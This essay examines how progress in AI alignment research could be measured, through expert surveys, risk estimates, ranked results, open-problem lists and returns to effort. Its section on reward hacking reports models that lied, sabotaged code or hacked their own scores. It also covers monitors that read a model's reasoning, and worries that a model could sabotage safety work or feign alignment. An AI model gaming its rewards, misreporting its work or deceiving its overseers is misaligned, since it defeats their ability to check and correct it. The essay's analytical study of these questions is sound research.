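A later analysis turned this into a normal distribution centred on 2037, with a standard deviation of ten years. Comparing that distribution with public forecasts of AGI gave a 59 per cent chance that the solution would come before AGI. The organisers chose the standard deviation only for illustration, and the centre came from a few people in one room, so the 59 per cent is only of historical interest.

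The same analysis averaged 24 researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AGI and got 29 per cent. Two of the researchers objected that it had misrepresented them. One had given 30 per cent for a single, very specific way of building AGI, and said his figure for the broader case might be about 10 per cent. The organisers suggested that a proposed method should count as a solution if a panel of 15 recognised experts were, on average, at least 75 per cent confident that it would make advanced AI increase human flourishing.

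Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop of AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed a much larger sample for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024). They recruited about 125 alignment researchers, almost all through a post on the forum LessWrong. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They generally disagreed with the statement "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment" and with the claim that current research covers the space of plausible approaches well.

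A field can be off track because it is heading in the wrong direction or moving too slowly. Adding people would help with the second problem but might do nothing for the first, and the question doesn't distinguish between them. Answers also depend on both research progress and when researchers expect AGI. If they came to expect it sooner, more of them would disagree with the statement even if alignment research had gone as they had hoped.

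Berg and colleagues took the result as support for pursuing neglected approaches, as AE Studio wants to do. The same result would equally support hiring more people for the approaches researchers already like. Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations and least enthusiastic about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer the first two because progress there is more tangible and measurable. If they are right, expert judgment is not fully independent of paper counts and benchmark scores, since experts may be impressed by the same kinds of progress that those metrics capture.

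Only about 40 per cent of the respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more. Most could say how far the field seemed from its goal in 2024, but few could compare it from memory with the field of 2019, which is the comparison useful for measuring change.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), the most recent survey with published results, covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk and agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. The survey had no question about progress, but in memos they wrote for the summit, respondents disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought that developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in recent models, while others considered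 current models meaningfully misaligned, in a way that would be catastrophic in more capable ones.

Their spending preferences are weak evidence of how far the field has come, because a person could think alignment is going badly and still prefer to fund policy work. Only 15 per cent included technical safety research among the three fields they thought should get significantly more resources, which put it tenth of 14. On average they also leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. One respondent explained that their own answers focused mainly on which issues seemed most neglected.

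Who gets invited also matters. One commenter thought the summit represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on the subject, and another pointed out that people who consider AGI distant rarely become AI safety leaders. A trend based on such events could reflect changes in the guest list.

*Community polls on alignment controversies II* asks both the public and a panel of 15 alignment researchers how likely various statements are to be true, including that safety benchmarks will become useless. One reader objected that his answer on benchmarks could be anything from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how many benchmarks the statement covered and how useless they had to become. Another changed an answer considerably after a comment clarified what the question meant. That reader also thought that the planned repeats would make the polls more informative. If the wording and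 the panel stay the same, repeated polls could eventually show a change in opinion, although its size would be hard to interpret.

### Falling estimates of risk

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are a doubtful substitute for judgments of progress, though many experts have published them and some have changed theirs. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research funding agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. If we treated the risk as a measure of unfinished work, this cut would suggest that alignment had made enormous progress.

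The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, and current models had turned out to be more aligned than Dalrymple anticipated. Part of the good news about alignment is that the problem has proved easier than expected, which is different from progress made through research. In 2019, leading AI researchers were still debating whether a machine could ever learn human values. Language models then learned a good deal about those values from their training text, though their developers had chosen that training method mainly to make them capable. A returns estimate that counted the whole fall in risk as research output would credit alignment researchers with this improvement.

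Risk estimates also depend on politics. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, who thinks the risk is very sensitive to how hard people try. He has written that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. An election or a treaty could therefore change his estimate without any new research.

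### The estimate that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done

In 2026, an alignment researcher posted a more direct estimate on the Alignment Forum. He judged that the field was about 10 per cent of the way to solving alignment, or perhaps 20 per cent excluding laborious work on details. He started with a scale of difficulty drawn up by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which Hubinger also uses, running from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. He asked how much work each of the three middle problems had taken, and what people had achieved after putting in as much work as alignment has received so far.

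| Problem | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP | 1971–2026, unsolved | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety, including alignment | 2001–2026, unsolved | 3,600–27,000 |

All of these totals are rough estimates from language models. For AI safety, the researcher asked the models several times and got ranges that sometimes did not overlap. One run of Claude Opus gave 5,300–8,700 person-years, while one run of ChatGPT gave 12,000–26,000. He took the lowest and highest figures from all the runs and added a little for theoretical work on how neural networks learn. The middle of the resulting range is about 10,000.

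The models' estimates differed mainly in how far they scaled up McAleese's headcount to include people it leaves out. Nearly all of them started from that headcount, so they share its faults, including inflated figures for the early years. More runs would not have made the estimate much more reliable.

By about 1870, people had spent 3,600 person-years on steam-engine safety. Engineers had good safety valves, inspectors were checking boilers, and physicists knew the first two laws of thermodynamics, but 75 to 88 per cent of the work remained. By 10,000 person-years, in the 1880s, the problem was close to solved, and by 27,000 it was solved or nearly so. Few alignment researchers would describe their own field that way, so the researcher concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety.

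Rocketry passed the same totals between 1945 and 1954. By then engineers could fire a missile 200 miles, and most informed observers would have said a Moon landing was decades or generations away. The researcher thinks alignment is further along than rocketry was then, and therefore probably needs less work than Apollo did.

His comparison with steam engines is more convincing. About two-thirds of the total for steam-engine safety comes from boiler inspectors, who were not doing research. Without them, the total falls to between 5,000 and 10,000 person-years. Alignment researchers may already have done more research than that, and their problem is clearly unsolved. For the Apollo comparison, the researcher relies partly on the stock market, where investors are betting heavily that companies can build AGI and control it. Nobody was making a comparable bet on rockets in 1954. But investors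 might be right that AI will be profitable even if they are wrong that companies can control it.

Saying that a project is 10 per cent done requires knowing its total size, which nobody knows for alignment. The researcher admits that his percentages are a gut feeling, which he reached after reviewing the field's recent progress, partly by checking it against a list of difficulties from 2022. If every person-year contributes equally, his figures imply that the whole project would take between 18,000 person-years (3,600 divided by 20 per cent) and 270,000 (27,000 divided by 10 per cent). The low end is about the effort spent on steam-engine safety, and the high end is about a thirteenth of that spent on Apollo.

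The assumption that every person-year contributes equally matters even more. Suppose that alignment is 10 per cent done after 10,000 person-years. With equal contributions, the whole job takes 100,000 person-years. If progress instead grows with the square root of total effort, ten times the progress takes a hundred times the effort, or 1 million person-years.

The total amount of work can also change along the way. If researchers discover a new way for models to fail, the total grows and the percentage done falls, although they have learned something important. If a feared problem turns out not to affect language models, the percentage rises without any research on that problem.

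The researcher uses his estimate to argue for faster growth of the field. He calculates that if the workforce keeps growing by 20 per cent a year for five years, the field will by then have done about two and a half times as much work as it has now, which takes it from 10 to 25 per cent. With growth of 50 per cent a year, it would reach 40 per cent. These figures again assume that twice as many people make twice as much progress, so they are not evidence of what more people would achieve. The table compares them with a case in which doubling the workforce makes progress only 41 per cent faster (λ = 0.5).

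| Workforce growth over the next five years | Share done if λ = 1 | Share done if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 25% | 16% |
| 50% a year | 40% | 18% |

The faster growth adds 15 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second. By the fifth year it also requires about three times as many researchers as the slower growth. A funder who knew that the field is 10 per cent done today could not determine from that which column is correct.

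### Disagreement over what counts as progress

Experts agree more about current models than about future ones. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher formerly at Redwood Research, told Transformer that he left his AI safety job in December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. Hubinger also thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he expects the problem to get much harder. They disagree about how much success with today's models helps to align much more capable ones.

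Garriga-Alonso's case resembles a proof by induction. He argues that an aligned model can help people supervise a slightly more capable one, which can then help with the next. He considers Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, an adequate starting point. He also cites an experiment in which people with limited expertise, helped by AI, managed to supervise a stronger misaligned model. If each step works, almost all the work on aligning current models counts as progress on the whole problem.

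Hubinger accepts this as the main hope and thinks it has a reasonable chance of working, but he has two worries. The first is that the capability gap between successive models may grow, which would make each model harder to align than the last. Other researchers replied that whether the gap grows depends on the units chosen for capability. His second worry is that a misaligned model working on safety research could sabotage it and align its successor with itself instead of with people.

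His essay covers the reasons to expect alignment to be hard and whether researchers have encountered each one yet. The first is that people may have to oversee systems smarter than themselves. Researchers have not yet faced this problem, because a person can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly told the publication Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode".

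Another reason is that models may behave well in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave badly elsewhere. Hubinger thinks researchers have met only an easy form of this problem, because the misaligned models so far have been easy to recognise. They often write their bad intentions into their visible reasoning. He is most worried about models trained to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, because such training could reward them for acquiring resources and power. Companies had done little of this training when he wrote.

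Hubinger reports clear progress on one point, a negative result that would not have appeared in a benchmark or a list of successful methods. He used to give a 5 to 10 per cent chance that merely training a model to predict text would produce a coherent misaligned agent. He has lowered this to between 1 and 5 per cent because it has not happened even in much larger models.

People who hold these views could agree on every fact about a piece of research and still disagree about how much closer it brings the field to its goal. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it malicious in general. By June, teams at several organisations had explained why and found ways to reverse it. The researcher who made the 10 to 20 per cent estimate calls the problem pretty much solved and considers the work an impressive success. Under Hubinger's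 criteria, the problem is an easy case, because anyone could see that the models were misaligned.

People disagree even more sharply about Claude 3 Opus. Hubinger considered what the model would want if it knew more and had reflected for longer, and what an average person would want under the same conditions. He thought choosing which to trust would be a close call, and that he would probably pick the model. A commenter replied that the model had covered "Not more than one millionth" of the distance to matching the average person in this respect. Averaging the two judgments would put the model about halfway there, a position neither of them holds.

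Some researchers go further and think that controlling superhuman AI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, or that only a few people are working on. On that view, most of the 3,600–27,000 person-years went to preliminary exploration at best. Hiring another thousand people to do the same kind of work would achieve almost nothing, while a small group working on the right question might solve the problem. They would therefore expect the returns to depend mostly on what the new people work on. Averaging their survey answers with Garriga-Alonso's would hide this disagreement, so it would be more useful to estimate the returns separately under each view.

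### How consistently experts judge research

Even experts who agree about the goal may disagree about particular results. The organisers of NeurIPS have tested this twice, first in 2014, when they sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees, neither of which knew the other's verdicts. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. One accepted 44 papers and the other 43, but only 22 were on both lists.

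If the organisers had repeated the selection with other reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. Choosing at random would have replaced about three-quarters of them, so the reviewers did somewhat better than chance. They agreed much more often about weak papers, and both committees rejected 101 of the 166 papers.

The organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, when the conference was several times larger. The committees disagreed about 23 per cent of them, and the set of accepted papers would again have changed by about half. The organisers also asked authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. When co-authors ranked the same two papers, they disagreed about a third of the time, although they presumably understood both papers well.

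Inconsistency of this kind matters less when experts judge a whole field than when they judge a single paper, because averaging many judgments removes most of their independent errors. It does not remove the errors the experts share, just as averaging studies by copies of one AI model does not remove the errors those copies share. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers did not predict how often those papers were cited. This suggests that a panel asked to pick out the field's most important results soon after they appear may not do it well, although citations are a poor measure of quality and the reviewers may have been right.

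Expert judgment can still catch failures that a simpler measure would miss. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, for example, mentions a study of open problems in which experts rejected both of an AI agent's papers. Both would have counted as successes if the measure had been the number of finished papers.

Two verdicts are a small sample, and expert judges may be biased. Alignment is a small field, so the people best able to assess a result are likely to have worked on it or on a rival to it, and they may favor their own approach.

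### Comparing results in pairs

Most people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen used such comparisons in *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), an article in *The Atlantic* about whether science was producing less for the effort put into it. They asked 93 physicists from leading departments which of two Nobel-winning discoveries, such as the neutron and the background radiation left over from the early universe, had contributed more to scientific understanding. The physicists judged 1,370 pairs in total.

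Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often discoveries from each decade beat those from other decades. In physics, discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s won most often. Similar surveys in chemistry and medicine suggested at most a slight improvement over time. Meanwhile the number of scientists and the money spent on them had grown enormously, so Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was achieving far less per person and per dollar.

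If the best discoveries have not become more important while effort has multiplied, output per unit of effort has probably fallen. We can conclude this without knowing the exact value of any discovery. With more scientists, the best discoveries should improve by luck alone, so the lack of improvement is a little more worrying than it looks. However, Nobel committees ignore whole subjects, including computer science. They also give out a limited number of prizes each year, so we cannot tell from the prizes whether the number of good discoveries just below that level has grown.

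A similar study of alignment could start with a list of, say, 100 results from the past ten years. The list should include forum posts, methods that companies use and negative results as well as conference papers. Each judge would see two of them at a time and decide which did more to help people make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A standard way to turn the answers into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each result a strength s:

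probability that a judge prefers result i to result j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If judges prefer the first result to the second three times out of four, the first result's strength is three times the second's. Judges do not have to compare every pair, because the model can link two results through others that judges have compared with both.

The study would be feasible. If 100 alignment researchers each judged about 15 pairs, as the physicists did, they would make about 1,500 comparisons, and each result would appear in about 30. The share of comparisons that a result wins would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell strong results from weak ones, but not to rank those in the middle.

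Judges' biases would be harder to deal with than the cost. Judges know what happened after each result, so they will tend to think that a method which later became popular was always important. Learning from human feedback, for example, looks more important now than it did in 2017, before OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Organisers could reduce this bias by asking about every result at the same age, such as five years after it appeared, but they would then have to wait five years to add each new result.

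Judges are also likely to remember recent work better, and if they favour it for that reason, the field will seem to be speeding up. They could instead favour older results, because their value has had more time to become clear. Collison and Nielsen stopped at the 1980s because Nobel committees had rewarded very little work done after 1990. An alignment study couldn't leave out the last thirty years, because the whole field is younger than that.

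Researchers may also favour their own line of work. In the survey by Berg and colleagues, respondents found interpretability far more promising than theory, and a similar panel might prefer an average interpretability paper to a good theoretical one. As people moved between topics, the ranking would change even if no result had become more or less useful. Organisers could ask equal numbers of people from each line of research and stop them from judging their own papers. They could also publish separate rankings for people who expect today's methods to work on superhuman systems and people who don't.

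Even a ranking free of all these biases would not give a growth rate. Suppose judges rank a result from 2026 above one from 2024, and that one above a result from 2022. The same ranking would fit values of 10, 11 and 12, from oldest to newest, which grow by less than 5 per cent a year, and values of 10, 40 and 160, which double every year.

Bradley–Terry strengths can't supply the missing values, because they measure how often judges agree, not how much better one result is. If every judge thought the 2026 result was very slightly better than the 2024 one, it would win every comparison, and its estimated strength would be infinitely greater. An important result that divides opinion could get a strength only a little above average.

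Using the Jones law also requires the growth rate of accumulated progress, which depends on how many results each year produced and how much they added to earlier work. Organisers could ask judges for ratios, such as how many results like the older of two would be worth as much as the newer, and check whether the answers are consistent. A judge who thinks one result is worth three of a second, and the second worth four of a third, should say that the first is worth about twelve of the third. Judges who all overrate the same line of research could still pass this test.

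## Lists of open problems

Experts who rate old results know which ones later became popular, and this can bias their ratings. A list of open problems reduces this bias because the questions were written down before anyone had the answers. Some years after the list is published, an evaluator marks each problem as solved, partly solved, untouched, obsolete, or replaced by a better question. The share of solved problems measures output, and scoring the same list at several dates gives a time series.

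### What counts as one problem

The best-known list in AI safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), has only five items, each illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should not knock over a vase to clean faster (side effects) or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). It should do the right thing even if people can check its work only occasionally (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and it should cope with a move from an office to a factory (distributional shift). The paper suggests approaches and first experiments for each problem but sets no threshold for calling it solved.

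Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) set out four areas: robustness to rare events and attacks, monitoring, alignment, and systemic safety (using machine learning to reduce surrounding risks such as cyberattacks). It divided these into about fourteen narrower problems, each with a motivation and research directions. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 list. Reward hacking reappeared as "proxy gaming" and side effects as "unintended consequences". Safe exploration no longer had its own heading, which could mean that researchers had solved it, lost interest in it or folded it into something else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls the later survey complementary to the earlier one. That seems right, but it also means that nobody can infer progress from the differences between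 them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a very different list in 2022. *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* gives numbered reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky described it as "a poorly organized list of individual rants". Some of the items are research problems, such as making good behaviour learned in safe training carry over to dangerous situations, but others are not. For example, MIRI's version includes the point that companies cannot just decide not to build the technology, because the necessary chips are everywhere. Alignment research cannot change that, so a scorer has to drop the item or never record progress on it.

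The problems in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) are much smaller. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, grouped them by topic, such as toy language models or simple algorithmic tasks. One reader made a *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* so that people could sort the problems by difficulty and look for one to work on, and asked them to report any work already done, partly to avoid duplication. If someone had kept the spreadsheet up to date, it would have roughly tracked progress on the problems.

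Two later lists are also broad. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Anwar and colleagues, groups more than 200 research questions under 18 challenges. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and 27 others, including Nanda, covers the need to improve the field's methods, find better ways to apply them to particular goals, and answer some social and technical questions around the field.

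Because the items differ so much in size, a count of solved problems depends mostly on which list one uses. If researchers had solved 100 of Nanda's problems and none of the five from 2016, the score would be 50 per cent on the first list and zero on the second. Pooling the lists would give 49 per cent, because the five large problems would hardly affect the total.

### The few attempts at scoring

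Retrospectives on these lists are scarce, and most cover a single item or make a general remark. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) returned to side effects five years after Amodei and colleagues described them. It cites a method that treats the reward an agent receives as an incomplete description of what people want, and reports that this avoids side effects "to some degree". A scorer could reasonably mark the item as partly solved on that basis. But according to the same passage, an agent has to understand the value of everything around it, which is hard even for people.

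By July 2024, Nanda already considered his list fairly out of date, and he added a note saying he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. For example, it did not mention sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out the concepts a model represents, which he by then considered one of the more interesting areas. His note didn't include how many of the 200 problems had been solved, but that mattered less to someone choosing a project than whether the remaining ones were still worth solving.

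The most thorough re-examination of Yudkowsky's list is in the 2026 Alignment Forum post that put alignment at 10 to 20 per cent done. The researcher who wrote it used the list as a record of what most people in the field, himself included, had believed shortly before ChatGPT came out. He thinks most of the concerns are still valid, and he sorts those that have shrunk by cause. Some do not apply to language models, some turned out to be mistaken, some became easier through luck that researchers then used, and some shrank because of hard research. Sorting by cause is more useful for estimating returns than a plain count, because only some of these changes are the output of alignment researchers.

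He crosses off the concern that an AI's concepts might be so alien that nobody could tell it to fill a box with diamonds. Language models learn from human text, which removed the concern without anyone having to solve the original problem. A user can make the request in ordinary language, and the model can reply with a question about whether industrial diamonds will do.

The researcher crosses the problem off on the assumption that superhuman AI will be based on a language model, or will at least be able and willing to consult one. Yudkowsky is more cautious about that assumption. If developers moved to a different kind of system, the problem could return, and the scorer would have to reopen an item that looked obsolete. The same researcher also reports that users can talk language models into almost anything, including things their developers have tried to prevent. Almost nobody in alignment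 had expected this problem, because people had worried that AI systems would cling to their goals. A list fixed before 2022 would record that the old worry had faded but omit the new problem.

His verdict on interpretability is more contentious. Item 25 on Yudkowsky's list is about how little anyone understands of what happens inside large models. The researcher considers this item nearly solved, because an interpretability team given a repeatable example of strange behaviour can now usually explain it within weeks or months. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many open problems had to be solved before the field could deliver many of its scientific and practical benefits. The two views are compatible if the first is about explaining behaviour someone has already noticed and the second is about giving assurance that a model has no other bad behaviour. The researcher himself says that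 nobody is close to certifying a whole model as safe by understanding all of its parts. Whether a scorer counts item 25 as nearly solved therefore depends on which of these two tasks they think Yudkowsky meant.

The Shallow Review, an annual survey of technical AI safety, starts with research and then links it to problems. Its 2025 edition sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. According to the review's *Methodology*, the compilers added their best guess about which problems from David Dalrymple's list of alignment problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded. These mappings cannot serve as a score because they record what an agenda is trying to solve, and an agenda that fails completely stays mapped to the same problem. They could still help measure inputs, because estimating returns for a single problem requires knowing how much work has gone into it, and none of the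 lists above records that.

Comparing editions of Shallow Review would be risky. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, while it estimates that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year. Part of the increase in links came from searching harder. The 2025 edition also reorganised the agendas, replacing a split between control and understanding with one between methods that look inside a model and methods that do not, and the compilers expect to change the categories again.

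### Reward hacking from 2016 to 2026

Reward hacking shows how hard it is to assign a mark to a single problem. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues gave six causes of it. For example, a robot may see only part of an office, so its designers reward it for how clean that part looks, and it closes its eyes. Bleach use may be a good measure of cleaning until a robot is rewarded for it and starts pouring bleach down the drain. In the most extreme case, the agent tampers with the device that computes its reward. Amodei and colleagues suggested ten approaches, from capping the reward to hiding from the agent how the reward works. They thought a full solution would be very difficult and expected the problem to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

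By 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues were focusing more on rewards that come from a neural network or from human approval. If a network scores an agent's work, the agent has an incentive to find the network's mistakes. If people do the scoring, the agent may benefit from deceiving them. Most of the directions they proposed therefore concerned two other parts of their list, robustness (to make a learned reward harder to fool) and monitoring (to catch deception).

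The 2026 researcher gives reward hacking an intermediate mark. He says that hardly anyone still trains models with the hand-written reward functions behind the older worries, but that learned rewards have loopholes too, and these problems often get harder as models become more capable. He also cites an experiment in which a weaker model monitored a strong reasoning model for reward hacking. The monitor caught 60 per cent of the hacking when it saw only the model's actions and 95 per cent when it read the model's reasoning.

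In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which it deliberately misused its own training environments to see what would happen if a developer were careless. The resulting model persistently pursued reward hacking and would lie or sabotage code to keep doing it. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers improved small models' scores on this problem, but sometimes hacked their own scores by resubmitting unchanged work.

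A careful scorer could mark the 2016 item on reward hacking as partly solved. Developers have largely stopped using the kind of reward that caused many of the original examples. They can also catch most of the hacking in at least one realistic setting, where a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would miss about 50 of 1,000 hacks, compared with about 400 for a monitor that doesn't. Once developers know how a model cheats, they can fix the training environment and retrain the model.

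Another equally careful scorer could mark the item as untouched. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues asked how to avoid reward hacking, and models still do it. They also considered detecting it with trip wires, which are tempting loopholes that raise an alarm if an agent uses them. They wrote that trip wires "don't solve reward hacking in itself" and warned that a capable enough agent might see through them. By that standard, catching 95 per cent of cases is valuable but doesn't solve the problem they posed. The scorer could add that reward hacking has become more common, as Amodei and colleagues predicted.

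These two scorers disagree about whether the item refers to the situations people had in mind in 2016 or to the behaviour in general, though they may agree about every experiment. The original text supports both readings. A third scorer might say that today's problem is different enough to count as a replacement.

Even one person can give the same problem two different marks. The 2026 researcher declares the concern about Goodhart's law, one of the six causes from 2016, solved. Under this law, a measure tends to stop working once someone optimises for it. His solution is for an agent to distrust plans whose results it cannot predict well. For instance, it could rate each plan at its average expected value minus five standard deviations of its own uncertainty. Earlier in the same post, he writes that Goodhart effects still apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning. This isn't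 necessarily a contradiction, since the solution concerns an agent's planning and the earlier remark concerns its training, but a score sheet with one box for Goodhart's law can't record both judgements.

### What a solved count leaves out

Reward hacking has also split into several problems. In the 2025 Shallow Review, relevant work appears under reinforcement-learning safety, monitoring of models' reasoning, and mild optimisation (building systems that settle for a good result instead of pursuing the highest possible score). Splitting is often a sign that people understand a problem better, but it makes the score arbitrary. If researchers divide one of the five items from 2016 into five narrower problems and solve three of them, while the other four items stay open, the original list scores zero out of five, or 0.6 out of five (12 per cent) with partial credit. If the scorer replaces the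 old item with the five new ones, the score is three out of nine (33 per cent).

The share of a list's problems that have been solved also depends on how the problems were chosen. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted ones ready for research. Such lists probably contain a larger share of tractable problems than alignment as a whole, so the share solved will overstate the field's progress. Yudkowsky chose the problems he thought would kill everyone, so a score based on his list is likely to understate progress.

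Some problems may not be visible yet. In MIRI's version of the list, Yudkowsky writes that an AI might deliberately appear more aligned than it is. He reasons that if this problem is about average in how early it appears as systems become more capable, around half of the alignment problems of superhuman AI will appear only after this one. He also expects some problems to return after an initial fix suppresses them in weaker systems. If he is right, evidence from today's models can't show that a problem is permanently solved.

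Authors who score their own lists know best what they meant, but they can be as biased as other expert judges. Someone who has warned for years that a problem is nearly impossible may be slow to admit that others have solved it. The 2026 researcher treats Yudkowsky's list as a statement of his own earlier views, although he did not write it, and says he is mainly disagreeing with his past self. He suspects he used to be too pessimistic. If so, some of the progress he sees is only a correction of that pessimism.

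### Agreeing on success in advance

Many of these disputes arise because the lists lack success criteria. Future authors could date their lists and include a criterion for each item, which would at least stop people from redefining a problem after seeing the results.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes close to defining a clear test for one of its problems, scalable oversight. As a first step, it suggests training an agent to play Atari games when it can see its reward only occasionally. Ideally, the agent would learn almost as fast as one that always sees its reward. A test could require an agent that sees its reward in 1 per cent of games to reach 90 per cent of the ordinary agent's score in the same training time. Two scorers would rarely disagree about whether an agent had passed.

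People who agree that a solution meets the criterion for success could still disagree about how much that matters. If an agent plays Atari with little supervision, we still know little about how people should oversee a system that writes better software than they can. The more precisely authors define success, the more likely they are to define something that matters less than the original problem. Publishing a criterion also makes it a target, with the same dangers as a benchmark.

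An open problem with a deadline still needs a criterion for deciding whether it has been solved. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) includes a promise that by 2050 people will have solved the "continually evolving" safety and security problems of AI, along with its other shortcomings. If the problems keep evolving, a scorer in 2050 will have no way to tell whether people have kept the promise. Yudkowsky's standard for alignment as a whole is clearer, because he counts it as solved if anyone survives, but nobody can apply that test until it is too late to be useful.

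With little effort, organisers could fix the wording and weight of every item when they publish the list, appoint two scorers who did not write it, and publish the cases in which the scorers disagree. New problems could go on a separate list with its own date, so that the old score stays the same. Waiting before making a mark final would also be sensible. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review and went unchallenged for years before someone found the flaw.

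### Logarithmic returns

Even with a good list and two scorers who agreed about every item, the number of solved problems would not rise in proportion to the work done, because some problems are much harder than others. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, argues that returns tend to be logarithmic in a field with many different problems, meaning that each doubling of the total effort so far produces the same amount of further progress.

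His argument assumes a field whose problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, with about as many needing 10 to 100 units of work as 100 to 1,000. It also assumes that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and that no single problem is worth vastly more than the rest. If researchers do the easiest problems first, each tenfold range of difficulty takes about ten times as much work as the one before, but contains about the same number of problems and yields about the same benefit. Every tenfold increase in total effort therefore produces the same gain, and every doubling produces a smaller gain that is also constant.

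To try this out, Cotton-Barratt imagined 100 equally valuable problems, of which the first costs 1 unit of effort and each of the others costs 1.05 times as much as the one before. The hardest costs about 125 units. If researchers start with the easiest, the first n problems cost

20 × (1.05^n − 1)

units in total. He also considered the opposite extreme, in which nobody can tell which problems are easy, so researchers divide their effort equally among all those still unsolved.

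| Total effort so far | Solved, easiest first | Solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 37 | 1 |
| 200 | about 49 | 16 |
| 400 | about 62 | 33 |
| 800 | about 76 | 51 |

When researchers start with the easiest problems, going from 100 to 200 units of effort solves about 12 more, and the next two doublings solve about 13 and 14 more. In the parallel case, the same doublings solve 15, 17 and 18 more. These gains are similar, but the starting levels are very different. With 100 units, researchers solve 37 problems if they know which ones are easy and only one if they have no idea. Knowing better where to look could therefore help more than several doublings of the workforce, at least early on.

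In the parallel case, returns deviate somewhat from logarithmic because the researchers have fewer and fewer problems to divide their time among. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the supply of problems shrinks this way in most real fields, since more work usually raises more questions. Alignment work also seems to raise new questions, as with jailbreaks and the splitting of reward hacking.

If returns are logarithmic and effort grows exponentially, progress is linear in time. If the problems above are solved from easiest to hardest, a field whose total effort grows by 20 per cent a year would eventually solve just under four a year. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's 1978 report of roughly this pattern in science, where first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, and adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has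 followed a similar pattern. The drug approvals are weaker support than they look, though, because other things may have slowed drug development.

The logarithmic rule should work best in the middle of a field's life. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, though he is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields, but in new fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total, so doubling the total gave 41 per cent more of them. Alignment is young enough for the square-root pattern to be plausible.

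Logarithmic returns are also inconsistent with a constant r in the Jones law if A is simply the number of solved problems. The easiest-first column shows this if the workforce has been growing steadily for long enough that total effort grows at the same rate. Dividing the growth of solved problems by the growth of effort then gives an r of about 0.4 between 100 and 200 units, but about 0.3 between 400 and 800 units. The estimate falls even though the researchers and the pattern of problems haven't changed, because each doubling of effort adds roughly the same number of solved problems to a larger total.

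### When one problem matters most

The table is based on the assumptions that all problems are equally valuable and that solving one doesn't change the effort needed to solve another. Neither is likely to be quite true of alignment. A good interpretability tool, for example, might make a dozen other problems easier to solve, in which case returns would diminish more slowly than they appear to in the table.

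Counting solved problems is especially misleading if success depends on one very hard problem. Suppose that the hundredth problem takes 10,000 units of effort instead of 125, and that the other 99 solutions are of little use without it. Researchers who start with the easiest problems would solve those 99 with about 2,485 units. A scorer would report that the field had solved 99 per cent of its problems, when it had done only 20 per cent of the work and produced little of practical value. People who think that controlling superhuman AI requires an idea nobody has had yet believe alignment is in roughly this position.

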